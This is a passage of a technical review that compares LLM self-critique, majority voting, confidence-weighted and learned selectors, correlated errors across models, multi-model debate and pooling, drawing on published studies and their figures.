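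Another objection in the survey was that researchers often fail to compare self-critique with strong alternatives, such as using several model calls to generate independent answers and choosing among them by vote. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a vote among three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%. A slightly later version of the same model scored 75.1% after self-critique, which also took three calls. They also tested a debate in which three copies of the model read and criticised one another's answers. After two rounds and nine responses, the debate scored 83.0%, while a plain vote among nine responses scored 88.2%.

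Later work has not always met these standards. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares eleven correction methods on seven datasets, with about 100 questions from each. Averaged over the models, *Self-Refine* raised accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, from 18.6% to 40.7%, and Chain-of-Verification raised it to 37.4%. But random guessing on GPQA's usual four-option questions would score 25%, and Qwen2.5-72B, a capable model, began at 9.9%. A score that far below chance probably reflects a poor prompt or unusable answers more than ignorance of science, and a second prompt can fix those problems without correcting any facts.

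When the first answers were already mostly correct, the gains in CorrectBench were smaller. On GSM8K, *Self-Refine* raised the average score from 86.5% to 91.7%, but a single call with an instruction to reason step by step gave 92.0%. On CommonSenseQA, *Self-Refine* raised the average by 1.1 points, while RCI (the early method behind the "find problems" prompt) lowered it by 3.7 and *Reflexion* without its outside feedback lowered it by 16.1.

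CorrectBench also has unusually good data on how individual answers changed. On HotpotQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification corrected 52% of its wrong answers and changed under 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because it answered 88% of the questions correctly to begin with, those rates give a net gain of only 0.2 points. On GPQA, where it began at 32%, it corrected 32% of its wrong answers and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones, which would add about 19 points.

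The clearest case of weak first answers is in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which tested 29 open models. Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%, but it also made 19% of the model's right answers wrong. In CorrectBench, the same model's first answers on GSM8K were 81.6% correct. The revised accuracy was about half of what a better first prompt would have achieved, so the gain is little evidence of whether a model can find its own errors.

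### The balance between keeping and fixing

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the group that derived the limit on repeated revision, looked at how the prompt changes r and d. It tested eleven models and measured separately how often they kept a right answer (1−d) and how often they fixed a wrong one (r). Most models were better at keeping right answers. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-72B kept 99.9% of its right answers and fixed 7.5% of its wrong ones. The Llama 3 models were more likely to change their answers, both right and wrong.

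The researchers then gave Llama3-8B three revision prompts. One asked the question again, one encouraged the model to trust its answer, and one told it to look for errors. The results on BoolQ's yes/no questions are below. The final accuracy for the last two prompts is calculated from the measured rates.

| Prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy (62.3% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
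| Ask again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| Trust the answer | 96.1% | 8.9% | 63% |
| Look for errors | 54.6% | 62.3% | 57% |

The instruction to look for errors doubled the share of wrong answers the model fixed but still lowered accuracy. The model switched 62% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones, so it could partly distinguish between them. But its starting accuracy was 62%, so it had many more right answers to lose. The same calculation gives a loss of about two points on GSM8K and eight on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Asking the question again without that instruction raised accuracy on all three tests, so the explicit criticism caused the harm in this experiment.

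Showing the model examples of revisions had the same effect as rewording the prompt. More examples in which a right answer was left unchanged made the model keep more answers and fix fewer, while examples of successful corrections had the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues found that only further training made the model better at both keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

Zhang found a similar pattern across more models. Eleven models revised the same first answers to BoolQ under five instructions, ranging from "stay" to "switch". All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. The more forcefully a prompt encouraged switching, the more the correct answers lost outnumbered the wrong answers fixed. In the wider comparison, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether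 a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Zhang could check the paired records of individual answers for only two of these runs, so the totals are less certain than such exact counts might imply.

These BoolQ results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that eight of eleven models improved. Differences in starting accuracy again explain much of the gap. In Yang's trial, Qwen2.5-7B started at 58.8%, below the score for always answering "yes", and gained two points. In Zhang's trial, where the prompt included the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, it started at 80.8% and lost more than eight points.

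Starting accuracy may also affect r itself. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, describes an "accuracy-correction paradox" in which weaker models fix a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, possibly because a strong model avoids the easy errors and its remaining ones are harder to fix. The GSM8K results of Yang and colleagues fit this pattern, with the weaker model having the higher correction rate in three of four pairs from the same developer. But on MMLU and BoolQ, the stronger model had the higher rate in six of eight pairs. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 50% of its errors and GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed 21%. The paradox therefore seems limited to some mathematics tests.

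### Where critique worked

The best evidence in favour of self-critique is the trial by Stav and colleagues, published in June 2026. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro, all at a temperature of zero and with no outside feedback. The provider withdrew the preview of Gemini 3 Pro partway through, so the HLE results are from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose tasks on which critique had a reason to work, rather than testing whether it works in general.

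The first was a set of 234 SAT puzzles, which are lists of conditions such as "x17 is true or x18 is false" that must all hold. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions, so there are more than half a million combinations to search, but checking a proposed solution takes only 40 small steps. The second was BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of 23 difficult tasks, most of them reasoning problems, which the researchers divided into open-answer and multiple-choice tasks. The third was the text-only multiple-choice part of HLE. The table shows accuracy before and after critique, in per cent.

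| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

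On the SAT puzzles, critique removed an average of about 66% of the errors, by the researchers' count. Every model improved significantly, and none changed correct answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. On BBEH, all five models improved significantly when they had to write the answer themselves, but only DeepSeek and Flash Lite did when they chose from a list. Wrong options may lead a model to switch answers, as Huang and colleagues suspected. But the written-answer and multiple-choice halves of BBEH contain different tasks, so the answer format may not be the cause.

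To find out why critique helped on some tasks more than others, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate how easily answers to each of the 23 BBEH tasks could be checked without outside information. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from critique. Ratings of how much reasoning a task required had a correlation of 0.54. Grid puzzles of the "who owns the zebra?" kind gained 16 points, while movie recommendations lost four. Checkability matched the gains only loosely, since the zebra puzzles were rated well below the middle of the scale and the task rated easiest to check, completing sequences of brackets, gained only three points. For Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro individually, the correlation with checkability was not significant.

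The trial's revision prompts also gave the models help that the first prompts did not, a weakness the 2024 survey warned about. On BBEH, the first prompt told the models to act as a "precise short-answer engine" or to answer with one letter, while the revision prompt let them think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no new information about the task, but permission to reason can raise accuracy by itself. That could account for some of the gain, especially on the tasks that require the most reasoning. It explains the link with checkability less well, because the ratings for reasoning and checkability were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.19). On SAT, the second prompt spelled out how to check a solution, which the first did not.

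The HLE prompts allowed a fairer comparison because both asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the gains were smaller. Only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly. Claude Haiku first answered 22 of the 200 questions correctly, then got 17 of those wrong after self-critique. DeepSeek did the same with 17 of 27, Flash Lite with 17 of 33 and Mistral with 12 of 19. All four models overturned more than half of their correct answers, so they weren't recognising errors very well.

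These models gained anyway because they had few right answers to lose, and perhaps because HLE's filtering favours questions with a tempting wrong option. A model that abandons the tempting option gains on average even if it picks a new one at random. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, which was DeepSeek's final score.

Tests on three word games also showed a risk of needless revision. In one of them, Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to the right words. Claude Haiku replaced its own clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, although the other four models improved. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs changing. Users can measure this rate without knowing the right answers.

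The researchers always compared one model call with two or three and ran no voting baseline. The results therefore show that critique can beat a single answer on some tasks, but not that it's the best use of the extra calls. On HLE, a vote among three samples might have done as well. For SAT, a few lines of code could check any number of sampled solutions without error.

### Checkable puzzles and remembered facts

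The SAT results refute the broadest form of the sceptics' claim, that models can't improve their answers without outside information. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) had already argued against it. Even if the detailed checking instructions contributed, the models carried out the checks themselves and seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one. The argument that the first response must already be the best does not hold here, because going through a list of conditions gives the model information it did not have when it guessed a solution. The results do not refute the survey's narrower claim, which made an exception for tasks with easily checked answers, because they mostly fall within that exception.

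A model can't check a remembered fact against a list of conditions. If it gives the wrong year for a battle, such as 1643, nothing in the answer shows the error, and the model can only draw on the same memory again. It might detect a conflict with another fact it recalls better, such as the commander's death in 1641, but many questions don't allow such a check.

In trials on factual questions, self-critique produces small gains at best when the first answers are reasonably good. Without articles to consult, GPT-3.5's accuracy on HotpotQA went from 26% to 25% and GPT-4's from 49% to 43%, though with only 100 questions these changes could be chance. On MMLU, asking again helped nine of the eleven models tested by Yang and colleagues, but none gained more than 1.8 points, and GPT-4 Turbo lost two. Accuracy on the sports-knowledge task in BBEH fell by 2.5 points on average. In most of the apparent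 exceptions, such as GPQA in CorrectBench, the first answers were about as accurate as guessing or worse.

*On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) tracked a model's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, through a series of revisions. It measured how many questions the model had answered correctly at least once, a cumulative count that can only rise, and also its accuracy at each step. Accuracy fell sharply because the model kept abandoning right answers, and eventually its answers changed about as they would at random. The model often produced the right answer at some point in the series but failed to identify it as the one to keep.

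Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied this wavering on the 3,270 simple factual questions in the BoolQ evaluation set. They found failures even in o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Revision made models waver in both their intermediate and final answers, and the revision prompt itself biased the answers. Repeating the original question in the revision prompt helped, as did training the model on a few examples. Repeating the question adds no facts, so if it reduces the errors, some of them must come from the prompt drawing the model away from the question, and not from new evidence about the answer.

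Song and colleagues found a similar difference between puzzles and facts without any critique, when models that filtered their own samples improved on Sudoku but barely on trivia. Telling a model to test each condition and revise if any fails helps on a puzzle with explicit conditions, but telling it to find the mistake in a factual answer mostly makes it change its answer more often. The more accurate the model is, the more likely it is that the abandoned answer was right.

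## Experiments with voting and other ways of choosing among answers

Sampling several answers avoids the main danger of self-critique, which is that the prompt pushes the model to abandon a right answer. But the method used to choose among them can still discard a right answer. Some methods choose by how often an answer occurs, and others by how confident the model is in it, how a judge rates it, or how popular the model expected it to be.

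### How the selectors work

Suppose a model answers the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" five times, saying yes three times and no twice. The right answer is no, because the capital is Harrisburg.

A majority vote returns the most frequent final answer, here "yes". Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2022 as self-consistency. They meant it for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning, where faulty reasoning can lead to many different wrong answers but sound reasoning leads to the same right one. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports typical gains of 5–20% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so errors can't spread across many answers as they can on a mathematics problem.

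Confidence weighting replaces each vote with the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model answers "yes" three times, with 50%, 50% and 60% confidence, and "no" twice, with 90% and 95% confidence. The yeses add up to 1.6 and the noes to 1.85, so "no" wins. A simpler rule returns the most confident response, which here is also "no". In CISC, a version by Taubenfeld and others, the confidence is the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) reports that CISC matches the accuracy of a plain vote with over 40% fewer samples on average.

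Counting votes fails when answers are whole sentences, because two responses can agree in meaning without matching word for word. Universal Self-Consistency (Chen and others, 2023) instead puts all the candidates into one prompt and has the model pick the one most consistent with the rest. Asking the model to pick the best candidate is another option, but it helps only if the model is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. In *Self-[In]Correct* (2024), Jiang and others found that models are not reliably better at recognising right answers.

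A verifier is a separate model trained on answers marked right or wrong. It scores each candidate answer, and the system selects the one with the highest score. Cobbe and others trained one for mathematics problems in 2021, and some later verifiers score each step of a solution. A verifier can pick a right answer that occurs only once, which a vote would discard if any wrong answer occurred twice. But someone has to mark the training answers, so training gives the verifier outside information.

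Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017 for human crowds, each voter also predicts how the others will vote, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted wins. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of a crowd wrongly vote yes and expect 95% of the crowd to do the same. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to vote yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". Since "no" gets 20% of the votes, it wins despite being the minority answer.

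The rule works only if a minority know the truth and also know that most others don't. Repeated samples from one model probably don't contain such a minority, because the same model produces the misconception, the right answer and the prediction.

### A test on questions without a checker

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five selectors on questions where no program or proof can confirm an answer: the majority vote, the single most confident response, the confidence-weighted vote, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. They took 25 samples per question from each of five open models, then applied the selectors to each model's samples and to the pool of 125 votes from all five.

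All the questions had two possible answers. There were 100 from BoolQ, 100 from Com2Sense (which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense), 100 about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). No selector gave a consistent gain over a single answer. The table shows each model's average accuracy with one answer and its accuracy with a majority vote, in per cent, at a temperature of 1.0.

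| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Future events | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | not reported | 52.6 → 53.8 | 27.3 → 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 | 10.1 → 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 | 28.2 → 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 |

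The vote beat the average single answer in eight of the 19 cases, lost in ten and tied in one. The largest gain was almost six points, for GPT-OSS-20B on BoolQ. This model's most frequent answer also changed most often between the two temperatures, on 9% of BoolQ questions, so more of its errors were probably slips. Gemma-3-4B, whose most frequent answers hardly ever changed, gained nothing on BoolQ.

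The other selectors were just as inconsistent. Weighting by predicted popularity raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on BoolQ from 61.1% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 74.0% to 66.9%. Weighting by confidence raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on BoolQ by four points but lowered Qwen3-32B's on HLE by eleven. With 100 questions, the margin of error is roughly eight to ten points either way, and wider on HLE. A large, dependable gain is therefore unlikely given these results, but the study could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

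Shared misconceptions can't easily explain why three models' accuracy on Com2Sense fell by more than 20 points with voting. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62.5% to 38.9%, which means that on the questions where the vote was wrong, its samples must still have been right at least 39% of the time on average. With votes that close, a second set of samples would often produce a different winner, on about 13% of all the questions by a simple binomial estimate. But across the four models on Com2Sense, the winning answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. An error in extracting or scoring the answers is a more likely cause, so these three results are poor evidence against voting.

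Denisov-Blanch and colleagues picked 35 HLE questions for their yes/no format, not their difficulty, but HLE's own filtering still favours questions that models get wrong. The majority votes scored between 9% and 29%, so always choosing the opposite answer would have scored between 71% and 91%. Any rule that often overturns the majority will look good on such a set.

The paper's appendix reports large gains on HLE from the surprisingly popular rule, but the main text concludes that no rule of this kind is reliable. Results for single models range from a gain of four points to a loss of more than five. The summary of the ICML 2026 version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, keeps the general conclusion and does not mention the rule. The reported gain on HLE is therefore not safe to rely on.

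On the questions about future events, the models did little better than chance, so their answers contained little knowledge that voting could combine. That leaves BoolQ as the best guide to ordinary factual questions. Voting helped two of the five models there and made almost no difference to the other three. These results may understate what self-consistency can do, because the prompts asked for one-word answers and the method was designed for written reasoning, which varies more from sample to sample.

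To find out why the models agreed, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave them random strings and asked for pseudo-random outputs. The outputs of different models correlated even though there was no right answer, so models can agree for reasons unrelated to truth. The experiment does not explain why they agree on false facts, because the correlation could come from a shared habit, such as favouring the first option, rather than a shared false belief.

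The same models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at predicting whether an answer was right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement as a warning sign to help decide which questions need a search, a tool or a human.

### Losing on most questions while gaining on average

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy even when it makes a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with taking a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

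Voting can raise average accuracy even if it hurts on most questions, because the total gains can be larger than the total losses. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them, it is right 20% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. On the other four, it is right 60% of the time. A single answer is then right 36% of the time on average. A vote among many samples almost always fails on the first six questions and succeeds on the other four, so it is right about 40% of the time. Voting loses about 20 points on each of the six questions but gains about 40 on each of the four.

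When the right answer is not the most frequent one, voting can lose no more than the model's original chance of being right, which is usually small on hard questions. The largest loss on any question in Bahuguna's data was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70. Voting with these models therefore still makes sense for someone who cares about the total score. The count of harmed questions overstates the harm because it includes questions the model was already unlikely to get right. Llama started close to the 25% that random guessing would score.

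The average gain was less certain for Qwen. Bahuguna had used 47 of the questions to form his hypotheses and kept the other 151 to test them. On those 151, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% both with and without voting, so its whole gain came from the first 47, which were easier. Llama's accuracy on the same 151 rose from 25.2% to 30.5% with voting.

One remedy is to vote only on the questions where voting helps. Bahuguna estimates that using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-answer accuracy. He also tested a rule that uses agreement among samples instead of the key. It took eight samples, accepted the most frequent answer if at least three-quarters of them gave it, and otherwise voted among 64. The rule scored 36.8%, against 36.9% for always voting among 64. It used about 40 samples per question on average, which saved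 money but did not improve accuracy.

### What agreement says about an answer

Users and software often treat agreement among samples as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 samples to test how well this works. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course asked three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

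On GPQA, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases and 48% of all cases, which implies that it was right in only about 35% of the cases with less agreement. High agreement therefore made the majority answer considerably more likely to be right, but it was still wrong almost half the time.

The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve of Ding's comparisons, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. It was lowest for the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave matching answers less often and was slightly more accurate, at 52%. When it reasoned step by step, its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time. If a model almost always repeats its answer, agreement is high whether the answer is right or wrong, so it does little to help a user tell which answers are correct.

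Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority choice had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini's on only 35%. Both models also avoided option D, whatever it contained. Fifty samples with the same option order can all share the same bias, which makes the vote look more certain than the model's knowledge warrants. Shuffling the options between samples would at least expose this bias.

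These figures are limited because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version, though Ding got the same pattern when he repeated part of the test with a recorded version. A few GPQA questions also seem to have ambiguous or wrong official answers, so some of the unanimous answers counted as errors may be correct. GPQA is much harder than the questions most people ask, so a user should not expect half of all unanimous answers to be wrong.

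Newer models show a milder form of the same problem. In a small check with 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were less consistent, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Bahuguna summarises a test by Zhang and others (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% stayed largely the same when the researchers reworded the question. High agreement is more trustworthy when a model is mostly right, but a disproportionate share of the remaining errors are ones that asking again can't reveal.

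Agreement can still reduce the number of samples needed. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus formed used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate. Another 30 votes are unnecessary if they would not change the winning answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### Whether confidence can separate the candidates

Weighting votes by confidence can improve the outcome only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong answers *to the same question*. A general link between confidence and accuracy isn't enough, because the model may just be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, which helps only to decide which questions to trust it on.

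In a second set of samples from Qwen2.5-7B, Bahuguna measured the margin between the probability of the option letter the model chose and that of the next most likely letter. Across all questions, there was a small link between margin and correctness, with 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones above a high threshold. Within a question, he found no detectable difference between right and wrong samples. In samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically favoured the letter it chose by odds of at least 780 million to one.

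This is probably because the model's reasoning has already determined the answer by the time it writes the letter. One sample may reason to B and another to C, and each will then write its letter with near certainty. The uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model follows. This does not rule out every confidence score, since Bahuguna notes that the signals Taubenfeld and others tested for CISC did distinguish right from wrong samples within a question. One of these signals comes from asking the model afterwards whether its answer is true, which lets it judge the reasoning as a whole.

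On GPQA, though, Ding found none of three signals good enough to use alone. Over 50 questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the model's stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to its answer being true. With so few questions, the order of the three signals could be due to chance.

### Learning to pick the right candidate

Marina and colleagues combined several weak signals instead of looking for one good one. They sampled 99 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and trained a small program to rank them, using questions with known answers. The program uses five features:

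- the length of the answer
- how often it occurs compared with the most frequent answer
- how close it is in meaning to the other candidates
- how well each step of the reasoning fits the rest
- how far different samples reach the answer through similar steps

On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, the ranker needed 18 samples to beat a plain vote among 99. With 99 samples each, the ranker's accuracy was 6.8% higher than the vote's on PopQA, 8.0% higher on HotpotQA with no articles provided, and 3.6% higher on competition mathematics. These gains are relative, so a 6.8% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 43%.

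This is some of the best evidence that a selector can do better than a vote on factual questions. The right answer was sometimes present without being the most frequent, and the pattern of the other answers helped the ranker identify it. However, part of the gain may come from how the answers were worded. Marina and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the official answer, and answer length was one of the two most influential features on the factual sets, so the ranker could have learned to prefer wording that this test accepts.

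The ranker also worked fairly well when they trained it on one factual set and tested it on the other, but much less well on mathematics after training on facts. It still fell well short of a perfect selector. None of its features check an answer against outside evidence, so they can't flag a false answer that is frequent, central in meaning and well supported by consistent reasoning.

One of the comparison methods scored each response separately, using a property of the model's internal activity, and returned the response with the highest score. It did worse than voting and sometimes got worse as the number of samples grew, as probability theory predicts when a few wrong answers get very high scores. Voting is hard to improve on because it protects against such rare errors, and CISC keeps some of that protection by using confidence only as a weight.

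### Pooling answers from different models

Different models might outvote a model that keeps repeating the same mistake, unless they often make that mistake too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and another 349 on 12,032. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% in the first group, where random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. In the second group, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

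Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues report that Goel and others reached the same conclusion in 2025 with a different measure of similarity. A group of the best available models may therefore be less varied than its list of developers suggests.

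Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models could choose the same one well above the chance rate without having any training in common. The cause hardly matters for a vote, since both models still vote for the same wrong answer. Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem for these figures. When an official answer is wrong, two accurate models may both choose the right one and be counted as sharing an error. Accurate models make few real errors, so such questions make up a larger share of the errors counted against them, which could explain some of the rise in matching errors with accuracy.

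Ding found that models from different companies shared errors, though in a much smaller sample. Of 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the twelve questions they both missed, which could still be chance. The models were usually confident in these shared errors.

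*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows how much this can reduce the value of a panel. The errors of its nine judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). The panel was unanimously wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Part of that gap comes from some items being harder than others.

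*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, treats the questions that every model misses as a limit on what pooling can achieve, because no way of choosing among the models' answers can get those questions right. There were almost no such questions on the multiple-choice version of GPQA, but there were some when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions. The multiple-choice result makes pooling look more promising than it is, because lucky guesses count as available right answers. Twenty models guessing at random would all miss a four-option question only 0.3% of the time, but no selection method could identify which of them had guessed right.

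Less correlated models may also help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. Suppose the first model accepts a false claim with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both accept it is:

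p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. Using classifiers based on the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts a quarter of all false claims, both accept 13.0% of them at the higher correlation and 11.1% at the lower. The actual benefit of using different families was smaller. Those pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and with a second type of classifier their rate was slightly higher than that of same-family pairs. When choosing a second model to check the first, its error rate matters more than who made it.

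They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, by asking both models about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, this method misses the error because their answers are consistent.

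### Letting the models confer

In a debate, models read one another's answers before answering again. This resembles self-critique, except that the reason to revise comes from other models. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a debate among copies of one model scored lower than a plain vote with the same number of responses.

Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* explains why such revisions are hard to control. A revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right. Blocking harmful revisions while allowing helpful ones therefore requires identifying which original answers were right, and a system that could do that would have little need for the debate. Hu tested how well signals such as stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activity distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the best signal ranked the right answer higher 64% to 89% of the time, depending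 on the model and test, compared with 50% for guessing.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Hu then told it that three peers had chosen the opposite, and it switched to their answer.

Groups of models tended to magnify whatever majority they started with. On TruthfulQA, groups in which most members began with the right answer reached a correct consensus at least 71% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing a group from 6 to 24 members made no difference. Groups of different models scored 60–66%, below their best member's 71–77%, so a user who knew which model was best would have done better to ask it alone.

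The models in Hu's revision tests saw how many peers chose each option, and sometimes the peers' confidence, but no arguments. The tests therefore measure conformity, and a debate in which one model points out a checkable mistake could go better. A panel that unanimously chose a wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a divided panel, which suggests that a system should show a model the disagreement among its peers as well as the majority view.

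Models that exchange messages can converge on a false claim even when most of them doubt it at first. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after a message from a peer, then simulated populations of 10,000 such models. If average confidence rises slightly with every exchange, it eventually reaches certainty wherever it starts. At one percentage point per exchange, a group goes from 20% to 100% confidence in 80 exchanges. In the simulations, populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims, regardless of which members exchanged messages with each other. The largest of the eight had 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much stronger models. It does show that consensus can grow without new evidence because models tend to agree with one another.

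### Where different models do help

Pooling works better when the answers are numbers and the models err in different directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate people's weights, small objects' weights and product prices from photographs, with 100 items of each kind. The median of the three models' estimates was more accurate than any single model's estimates, and combined estimates beat 68% of the individual guesses on average. Resampling at higher temperatures gave no significant benefit.

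In one example, two of the models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed it too high. The median of three estimates is never the furthest from the truth. Because the median can come from a different model each time, it can also be more accurate over a whole test than any one of the models. Resampling one model lacks this advantage, because a model that tends to guess low will do so in most of its samples.

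Forecasting is another favourable case. Talebirad and colleagues describe a tournament in which Schoenegger and others combined the probabilities that twelve models gave for 31 future events. The combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 human forecasters, though 31 questions are too few to reveal small differences. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no such benefit when models gave one-word predictions. A probability contains more information than a yes or no, so one model's forecast of 90% can outweigh two forecasts of 45%, even though a majority vote would be no. Most factual errors can't be averaged out this way. If one model names Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania and another names Pittsburgh, combining their answers doesn't produce the correct one, Harrisburg.

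## Audits of longer texts, claim by claim

Voting works on short answers because software can count how many match. A biography or a report may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so it can't be graded simply as right or wrong, and two samples seldom match. Researchers therefore split long texts into single claims and check each one. Several methods for reducing errors also work claim by claim, removing doubtful claims rather than choosing between whole answers as a vote does.

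### Scoring a text by its claims

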